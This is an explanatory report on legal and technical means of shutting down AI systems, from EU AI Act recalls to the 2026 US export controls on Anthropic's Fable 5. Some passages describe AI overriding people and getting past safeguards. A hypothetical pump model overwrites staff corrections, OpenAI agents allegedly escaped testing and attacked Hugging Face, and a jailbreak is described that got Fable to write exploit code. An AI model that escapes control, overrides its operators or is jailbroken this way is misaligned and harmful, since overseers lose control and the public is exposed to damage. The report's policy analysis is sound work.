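# Government power to control and shut down high-risk AI systems and critical infrastructure

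## What it means for a government to shut down an AI system

A government shuts down an AI system when it uses legal authority to make someone stop running it. This is usually a private company, since private companies build most of the leading systems and own or rent the computers they run on. Officials may find the authority in product-safety law, which lets regulators take dangerous goods off the market, or in national-security law, such as export controls. Some legislators want to add emergency laws written for AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic cut off every user because it could not check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. In July two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill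 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

"Kill switch" is the common but vague name for a government's means of shutting down an AI system. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want such switches without making clear who would use one, what it would do and when using it would be justified. An AI service is more like a chain of companies than the single machine the term suggests, so what a shutdown order stops depends on which company receives it.

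### How a model reaches its users

A hypothetical water company supplies a mid-sized city and pays an AI developer to use a model that plans its pumping. Every fifteen minutes the model receives tank levels, a demand forecast and electricity prices, and sends the pumps a schedule. One week the model starts cutting electricity costs by letting the tanks on high ground run low, and each new schedule overwrites the corrections staff have entered.

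During training, computers adjust a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs become useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to "post-training", which includes refining a model for specific tasks and letting it use more computing power when it produces an answer. A model may therefore behave differently months after passing its safety tests. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives this as one of two reasons why dangers surface only after release. The other is that the tests miss some dangers.

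Running a finished model is called inference. The developer does this in its own data centres or a cloud company's. The water company never receives the weights; it sends requests over the internet and gets answers back. This arrangement is called a hosted service.

Software that also acts on a model's answers is called an agent. Agents work through tools, which are connections that let a model send an email, run code or, in this example, set a pump. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents. It started from the premise that nobody had clear answers to some basic questions, including who develops the most influential agents and in which fields businesses use them. These gaps matter for any shutdown order because officials cannot stop an agent they do not know about.

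At least five parties could interrupt the water company's agent:

| Who acts | What they can stop | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Water company | The agent's connection to its pumps | Nothing outside the company |
| AI developer | One customer's account, one function, or the whole model | Anything from nothing to every customer's service |
| Cloud company | The rented machines that run the model | Other services on the same machines |
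| Data-centre operator | Power to a hall or a building | Every tenant there |
| Network operator | Traffic between the company and the data centre | Other traffic on the blocked route; the model itself keeps running |

The water company can make the narrowest shutdown, and probably the fastest, but it can't help a second utility whose tanks are falling for the same reason. The developer can act for all its customers at once, but only while nobody else holds the model's weights. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to hosted models and call restrictions on openly released ones largely unenforceable. If the water company had downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy, and ran it on a server in the pumping station, only the first row of the table would still apply.

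Not every law covers every row, either. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* distinguishes the "provider", who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the "deployer", who uses it. Its broader term, "operator", covers both, along with manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. A firm that only rents out computers or carries data is not on the list. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 includes a proposal that would target such firms directly. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, wants cloud companies to be liable for AI systems that escape human control and run on their hardware. Liability would give the companies a reason to find such systems and build the means of stopping them.

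### Four things that people call a kill switch

"Kill switch" can mean four different things. A minister who hears about the tanks and wants the model shut down may have a kill switch in one sense but not in another.

Shutting down an AI system may mean using a shutdown power, the legal authority to order a stop. A statute sets out who may give the order, to whom, and on what facts. *The Law of Stop* (2026) sorts laws and standards by who may halt an AI system and what they may halt. One of its entries is South Korea's framework act on AI, under which the government can order an AI business to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties. Because such an order requires a breach, the power might not apply to a model that complies with every rule but still causes harm.

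Shutdown may also mean a shutdown capability, the technical ability to stop a system. Engineers may have or lack this ability regardless of what the law provides. Under the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, organisations should have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to disengage or deactivate AI systems that stray from their intended use. *The Law of Stop* notes that no outside authority enforces this, and that the company decides for itself when to act.

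A government may have the power to order a narrower cutoff than the developer can carry out. The June 2026 order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could reliably comply only by cutting off everybody, so the restriction became a shutdown in practice. Something similar could happen in the pump case. If the water company bought its scheduler from a software firm that builds on the developer's model, the developer may see only the software firm's account. O'Brien and colleagues note that these second-order users are harder to identify, and that finding them may require customer checks and data-sharing rules. Without those, an order to disconnect one utility could cut off every customer of the software firm.

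A third meaning is a duty to maintain the ability to shut a system down before anyone needs it. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. In the pump case, that person would work for the water company, not the state. The American bill would impose a duty on companies and give a power to officials, but its short title does not distinguish between the two.

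A government shutdown of an AI system most readily suggests a device that the government operates itself, without the company's help. The American bill doesn't provide for one. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the company would do the disabling or throttling, and the scheme would still rely on its cooperation. The nearest idea in the House of Lords Library briefing is another proposal from the Center for AI Safety, a "symmetric international off switch" that countries would set up together to shut down escaped systems quickly. An order to a company fails if the company refuses, delays or has lost control of its own machines. A device in official hands would avoid some of those failures, but it would create a new risk that someone else might get hold of it.

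### Measures short of shutdown, and degrees of it

Many measures fall between leaving the model alone and turning it off. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call them "deployment corrections", a term the American bill also uses, and group them by whether they limit users, frequency of access, capabilities, or uses, with shutdown as the most extreme. The developer of the pump model could suspend the water company's account. It could cap the number of schedules per day, which would slow the damage and give staff time to catch up. It could block any schedule that takes a tank below a set level, or remove the tool that connects the model to the pumps, so that the model still proposes a schedule but a person has to enter it. It could forbid all customers from using the model to run physical equipment. A company can apply such limits by hand or set them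 to trigger automatically. Automatic limits make sense where a fault spreads faster than people can meet to discuss it.

Suspension goes further and temporarily stops the service for one customer or for all. Withdrawal and recall come from product law and fit software a little awkwardly. Under the EU AI Act, withdrawal prevents a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies to systems that deployers already have, and it means getting them back, taking them out of service or disabling them. On a plain reading, a regulator who withdrew the pump scheduler would stop other utilities from buying it, but only a recall would help the city whose tanks were already falling. The distinction is less clear for a service that the developer supplies afresh every fifteen minutes, because cutting off further supply would also end existing use. Downloaded software can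 stay in use after supply stops, so a recall means finding every copy.

Shutdowns also vary in severity. O'Brien and colleagues list removing the model from the market, disconnecting power to the part of the data centre that hosts it, barring its release until an independent review approves it, and decommissioning it, which can include deleting the model or physically destroying the equipment. Only deletion and physical destruction are irreversible. They also remove evidence of what went wrong, and the American bill would require companies to preserve the weights when they receive an order.

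Shutting down a model causes more disruption as more people build on it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few products depended on either at the time. They expected companies to hesitate more over shutting down models built into other businesses' software, and warned that in some industries an abrupt stop could lead to deaths. In one of their hypothetical cases, the developer reduces the number of requests allowed per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services and energy firms. In another, the developer cuts off the approved customers too, because attackers might break into their accounts. Exempting water companies from a shutdown makes sense when the problem lies elsewhere, but doesn't help if the problem is in their own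 pumps.

### Critical infrastructure as a place and as a status

Critical infrastructure means facilities and systems, such as power, water and telecommunications, whose failure would seriously harm security, health, safety or the economy. The EU AI Act takes its definition from a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities.

The water company uses AI, and either a faulty model or an abrupt shutdown can interrupt its supply. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies, advises infrastructure companies on how to avoid both kinds of interruption. It recommends that AI-enabled processes be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and that the infrastructure company, not the vendor, control whether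 AI features are on. It also recommends that data flow out of the control network to the AI, with no standing connection back in, and that AI have little active control without a human in the loop.

The hypothetical company followed almost none of this. If it had, stopping the model would be uneventful because an older program would take over the pumps. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need during an outage. If nobody on the night shift has run the pumps by hand for years, any stop is risky, whether the order comes from a minister or the company's own control room. The Center for AI Safety would go further and keep autonomous AI out of energy and water systems.

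The computers behind an AI service can also count as critical infrastructure. Recital 55 of the EU AI Act lists "critical digital infrastructure" alongside the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives the example of an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, where the centre is the infrastructure that needs protection. A regulator who cut power to the data hall that runs the pump model might therefore shut down one piece of critical infrastructure to protect another, and cut off unrelated tenants as well. If enough utilities came to depend on the same model, there would be a case for treating the AI service itself as critical infrastructure.

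### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Laws also differ over which AI systems they treat as high-risk. Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because its use appears on a list, which includes safety components in the supply of water. In the Commission's examples, an AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, but an AI forecast of electricity demand that helps to optimise a grid is not. The Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for comment until June 2026, define the category narrowly. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, that the company using it must be formally designated as a critical entity, and that systems that merely improve efficiency or cost are excluded.

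The pump scheduler would probably be excluded too, since its purpose is to make pumping cheaper. But the Act's definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and a scheduler that empties a tank could do that, so the classification is arguable. The duties for these listed uses start only on 2 December 2027. The UK, which had no AI-specific legislation when the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing, also regulates AI according to its use, under the rules of the field it operates in.

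Other rules classify systems by the model itself, not by its use. The EU AI Act has a separate category of "systemic risk" for general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the American bill would select systems by the cost of the computing used to develop them. If the water company's supplier runs one of the most capable models in the world, these rules cover it whatever it is used for. They do not cover a small specialised model, even though the tanks would empty just as fast if it stopped working.

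## Ordering unsafe AI off the market under ordinary regulation

Officials might not need an emergency law to stop the water company's pump scheduler. Some of the powers that regulators use on other unsafe products now cover software. The EU AI Act is mostly product-safety law. If an authority finds a fault in a system on the market, the company has to fix the system or withdraw it. Other regulators reach a similar result through privacy law, rules on illegal content or a lawsuit. Almost all of these routes depend on a broken rule, and establishing the breach can take from two days to several years.

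### From evaluation to recall under the EU AI Act

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which police the products on sale there. Under *Article 79* of the AI Act, an authority must evaluate an AI system once it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority checks the system against every duty in the Act that applies to it. The article sets no deadline for this evaluation.

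If the authority finds a breach, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline it sets, which can't be more than 15 working days away. The operator has to fix every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU, not only those in the country where the breach was found. Under the general EU rules on market surveillance, the operator normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an order takes effect, unless the danger is too urgent.

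If a company does too little or nothing, the authority must ban or restrict the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled, but only in its own country. It notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take similar steps. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified, normally within six months of the notification.

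If a regulator evaluates the pump scheduler in three weeks and the developer lets the full 15 working days run out, a national ban could follow after about six weeks. An uncontested ban would spread to the rest of the Union after about nineteen weeks. By then the system would have issued some 4,000 pumping schedules. This procedure suits a product with a lasting defect much better than it suits an emergency.

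The Act's faster mechanism is Article 20, which applies when the provider of a high-risk system has reason to think that the system breaches the Act. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell the businesses that use it. If the system also endangers people, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. Disabling a hosted service might take only minutes. The drawback is that the provider judges its own system and loses money if it finds a problem.

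Article 82 of the Act lets an authority intervene without a breach. If it finds that a high-risk system meets every requirement but is still dangerous, it can order the operator to remove the danger.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots and agents. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

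The article lets the Commission "request" action from a developer and fine one that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum would be €600 million. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make any resulting promises binding. The article does not let officials switch the model off themselves, so a developer willing to pay the fine could keep it running, at least for a while.

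The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the AI Act in July 2026 and gave the AI Office more to supervise. The Office has sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT would fall into the first group and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, into the second. Systems used in critical infrastructure are an exception to the first group and stay with national authorities, which would still handle the pump scheduler.

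In these cases the AI Office can inspect and seal business premises, demand access to a system, and order its withdrawal or recall. It can also impose daily penalties, capped at 5% of average daily income or turnover, until a company complies. Centralising these powers keeps the 27 member states from reaching different decisions on the same chatbot, but it also adds delay. A national authority that suspects that ChatGPT breaks the rules has to ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

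### What applies in December 2026

The recall procedure is already in force, but the EU has postponed most of the duties it was meant to enforce. *Article 113, EU AI Act* originally set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. The July changes moved the high-risk duties back because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Applies from | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
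| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Article 79 procedure, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models and its fines, and most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including water supply |
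| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A recital, or explanatory note, in the Act, reproduced in the online edition Springlex, applies the Article 79 procedure to high-risk systems, banned systems, and systems that breach the transparency rules. Until December 2027, a system can breach only the bans and the transparency rules. A regulator could therefore act today against an app that undresses people in photographs, but could not recall the pump scheduler for failing the high-risk requirements, because they do not yet apply to it. The provider's duty under Article 20 to correct or disable a system is on hold until the same dates.

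Even then, many systems will be exempt, because the high-risk duties will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. Under the new recitals, a developer that has lawfully sold one unit can go on selling identical ones with no extra obligations. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. It is hard to say how this will work for a hosted model whose developer retrains it every few months. The exemption will be short if regulators treat a retrained model as a new design. Otherwise, a pump scheduler that went on sale in November 2027 might stay outside the rules for years.

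General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have a shorter grace period, until August 2027. The Commission can already use its full powers over newer ones. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act also applies to companies outside the EU, so a developer in California or Hangzhou can't avoid it by having no office in Europe.

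### Blocking a service under privacy and content law

Privacy regulators can move much faster. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which lets regulators limit or ban such processing. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people.

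The order concerned data rather than the model, but ChatGPT can't answer people in Italy without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy and kept the service running elsewhere. Two weeks later the Garante published a list of conditions. OpenAI expanded its privacy notices, let people object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check, and the service returned on 28 April. The shutdown lasted about four weeks, and none of the changes it produced altered what the model could do.

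Italy would now find it harder to repeat its 2023 action against OpenAI. The company had no European headquarters then, so any national regulator could act against it. Since early 2024 an Irish subsidiary has been responsible for European users' data, which makes the Irish regulator the lead authority. Italy's regulator, the Garante, could still act alone in an urgent case, but only for up to three months.

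DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no such base in the EU when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. The Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January, two days after announcing its questions, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could often keep using it. The order had no fixed end date, and DeepSeek did not negotiate a return to the Italian market within weeks, as OpenAI had.

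South Korea's privacy regulator secured more cooperation from the same company with a milder measure. One difference was that DeepSeek accepted that Korean law applied to it, and an order against a foreign company works best when the company wants to stay in the market. In mid-February 2025 DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads in South Korea while it fixed its privacy practices, and existing users kept their access. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

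Governments blocked Grok because of the images it produced. Around the start of 2026, X users were asking it to undress women and children in photographs, and it often complied. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January under rules that make online platforms responsible for keeping prohibited content off their services. Malaysia followed a day later. Its communications regulator had already sent notices to X and to xAI, Grok's developer, and found that the companies, in their replies, relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines also blocked the chatbot that month.

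These were network blocks, which users could get around with a virtual private network that makes a connection appear to come from another country. The press also reported that Grok's account on X still answered some people in the blocked countries. The blocks still put pressure on X, which announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Other governments and regulators were pressing X at the same time, so the change can't be attributed to the blocks alone. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after twelve days, and Indonesia did so on 1 February on condition that X kept its commitments.

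The EU's newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, prohibits companies from offering an AI system that is meant to produce such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. In another case like Grok's, a regulator could use the AI Act directly and demand a fix to one function without cutting off the whole chatbot.

### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, let authorities both penalize domestic services and block foreign ones. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning and order a correction. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they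 can suspend the service.

For services based abroad, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, can tell other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking. It only has to show that a service breaks Chinese law, not that it is dangerous. Chinese law includes political content rules that require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". A chatbot that accurately describes the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings could therefore give regulators the same legal grounds to block it as one that explains how to make a weapon. This is a serious objection to broad triggers in any country, because a power to suspend services for any breach lets regulators enforce bad rules too.

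South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the science and technology ministry a narrower power. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches of the duties on labelling, safety and high-impact AI, and can order a company to stop or correct a breach. The company might be able to comply by adding a missing label or ending an unsafe practice, without turning off a model. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a large developer, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Korean power will therefore depend far more than the European one on companies' willingness to obey and their fear of bad publicity.

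### Asking a court for an order

Where no regulator has the right power, a government can sue. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. It argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removes safeguards from models during testing and had missed earlier signs of escape.

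The suit relies on two old, broad areas of law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which would include misleading the public about safety. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants orders that would make OpenAI end the unlawful practices and abate, or remove, the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation.

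Those penalties could be tiny. The complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total might be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading promise. Either way, court orders could matter more than the penalties, since a judge could dictate how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests. The state has not asked for ChatGPT to go offline.

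OpenAI disputes that it was uniquely careless. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since July. If the problem is common to the industry, there is less reason to single out OpenAI and more reason to adopt a rule that covers every company.

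This route is slow. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued in mid-November. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents, so establishing the facts alone may take months. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial, but only if the state persuades the judge that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than acting.

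A court can, however, act against conduct that product-safety law does not cover. The EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and nobody can withdraw or recall a model that its developer has never released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI. Under California's theory, a dangerous experiment can be a nuisance even if nothing is sold, just as a leaking chemical store can.

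Four non-profit groups are asking for more than the state. Four days before the state sued, they filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and quote the companies' own warnings of catastrophe. They want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their case is harder than the state's because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property. A judge may also hesitate to halt development across an industry under a general statute about unfair business.

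Lawsuits over ordinary products come closer to the recall model. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, which can make a seller pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. Florida seeks an injunction, damages and up to $10,000 per violation. A company facing many such suits may change its product before a court orders it to.

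### Recalling a model whose weights are public

An order under any of these powers works only if somebody can carry it out. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't get the copies back. The Commission could still ask for a recall under Article 93, which makes no exception for open-weight models, but it is less clear what the developer would have to do.

The AI Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" a system's removal from use, and it has no separate definition for models. A developer might therefore comply by making a serious attempt to remove its model from use by taking down its download page, asking other sites to delete their copies, and warning known users. Official supply would stop and careful businesses would probably switch to something else, but anyone who wanted to keep the model could do so.

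Italy's order against DeepSeek left the company's R1 model available to Italian businesses. DeepSeek had published the model's weights before the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, acted, and Microsoft began offering R1 on its own cloud the day before the order. An Italian business could keep using R1 without sending any data to DeepSeek in China. That was a good outcome for a privacy regulator, because its complaint was about how one company handled data. If the complaint had been that R1 could help someone build a weapon, the same order would have achieved almost nothing.

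The 2026 changes to the AI Act recognise that a developer's ability to correct misuse depends on how it released the system. A recital on the new image bans says developers should correct reported misuse, but only through measures that are reasonable given the method of release, and it names open-source releases as an example. A developer that runs its model through a website can watch for abuse and block it, while one that has given the weights away can mostly just improve the next version. Responsibility may also move to another company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one. That company becomes the provider, and the original developer generally keeps only a duty to help with information and access.

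Regulators can still act against the people who run the copies. Article 79 orders can go to any operator, including a business that only uses a system, and the new bans make it illegal to use even a lawful model to produce the forbidden images. If the water company had downloaded its scheduler, a regulator with grounds to act could order it to stop running the software, and the company would very likely obey because it has a known address and a public service to protect. The regulator would have to find every other user and order each one to stop, and would never find some of them.

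## Export controls and other national-security powers used on AI

Officials can use most product-safety powers only when someone has broken a rule. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, to force two of Anthropic's AI models offline worldwide in under five hours. It did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. National-security laws let officials act quickly, on evidence the public may never see. But Congress wrote these laws with things like chips, factories and telephone exchanges in mind, and they are poorly suited to AI services.

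### The launch and the jailbreak

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to repair their own systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. US officials and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable before the launch, and a person close to Anthropic said the government approved it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

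Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way to bypass the classifiers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

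Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with the White House on 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that it came up on a call about something else and that officials referred Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment.

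Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The administration had approved 111 organisations to get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Some press reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. According to one anonymous source in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos, and this suspicion may have been another motive.

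### The failed request to pull the model

On Friday 12 June, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met about Fable, then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Officials say they urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on a fix. Amodei defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw it. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

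A person close to Anthropic told Politico that nobody had begged or even asked. The person said the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without providing details of the threat.

In both accounts, officials wanted the model offline that day and Anthropic did not agree. The accounts differ on whether the company had a real chance to fix the problem first. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports a third version, in which an administration official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security. If that was the aim, the disagreement between the first two accounts matters less, because no fix Anthropic could have made that afternoon would have been enough.

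### Why a ban on foreigners cut off everybody

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so a Canadian working at Anthropic's offices on a temporary visa could no longer use either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

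The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

More notice might have allowed a narrower cutoff. For example, business customers could have vouched for their staff. Commerce later used a list of approved organisations to restore access for some of them.

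Some customers may not have known that they depended on Fable. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that some business software switches to the newest model automatically, and told companies to search their systems for connections to Fable or Mythos. If the water company's pump scheduler had run on Fable, a measure aimed at foreign military intelligence would have stopped it from scheduling pumps in an American city.

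### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, removing Fable did little to protect anyone from this technique, because an attacker could use another model.

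Officials thought the danger was far greater. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but it made a specific claim that outsiders could check by giving other models the same task. The government published nothing comparable during the dispute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found both the original and the revised safeguards extraordinarily strong. Such a finding is hard to reconcile with treating the original safeguards as an emergency.

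Officials still had some reason for caution. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using an unusually capable hacking model, and a tester had got past one of them within two days. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The evidence supports close monitoring and a quick repair more than cutting off every user, but officials had to decide before most of it was available.

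### The conditions and the lifting of controls

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick issued a second letter, which let selected "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

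Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and help develop standards for future models. It also promised to give officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power and staff for joint research.

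Fable came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, and these go to Opus 4.8 instead, which makes Fable slightly less useful.

Officials never fully explained which of these changes persuaded them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports only that Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up with hostile users. Another developer trying to avoid the same restrictions would have learned little about how strong its safeguards needed to be.

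### What an "is informed" letter normally does

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive civilian goods and technologies need a licence to leave the country. It normally does this through published rules, but it can act more quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. The requirement takes effect without public consultation.

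BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. In a typical letter, BIS might tell a manufacturer to stop shipping one type of machine to a few named factories. The manufacturer would know what it was selling and to whom, and other customers could keep buying.

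The letter to Anthropic gave two legal grounds. One was a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that provision before. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

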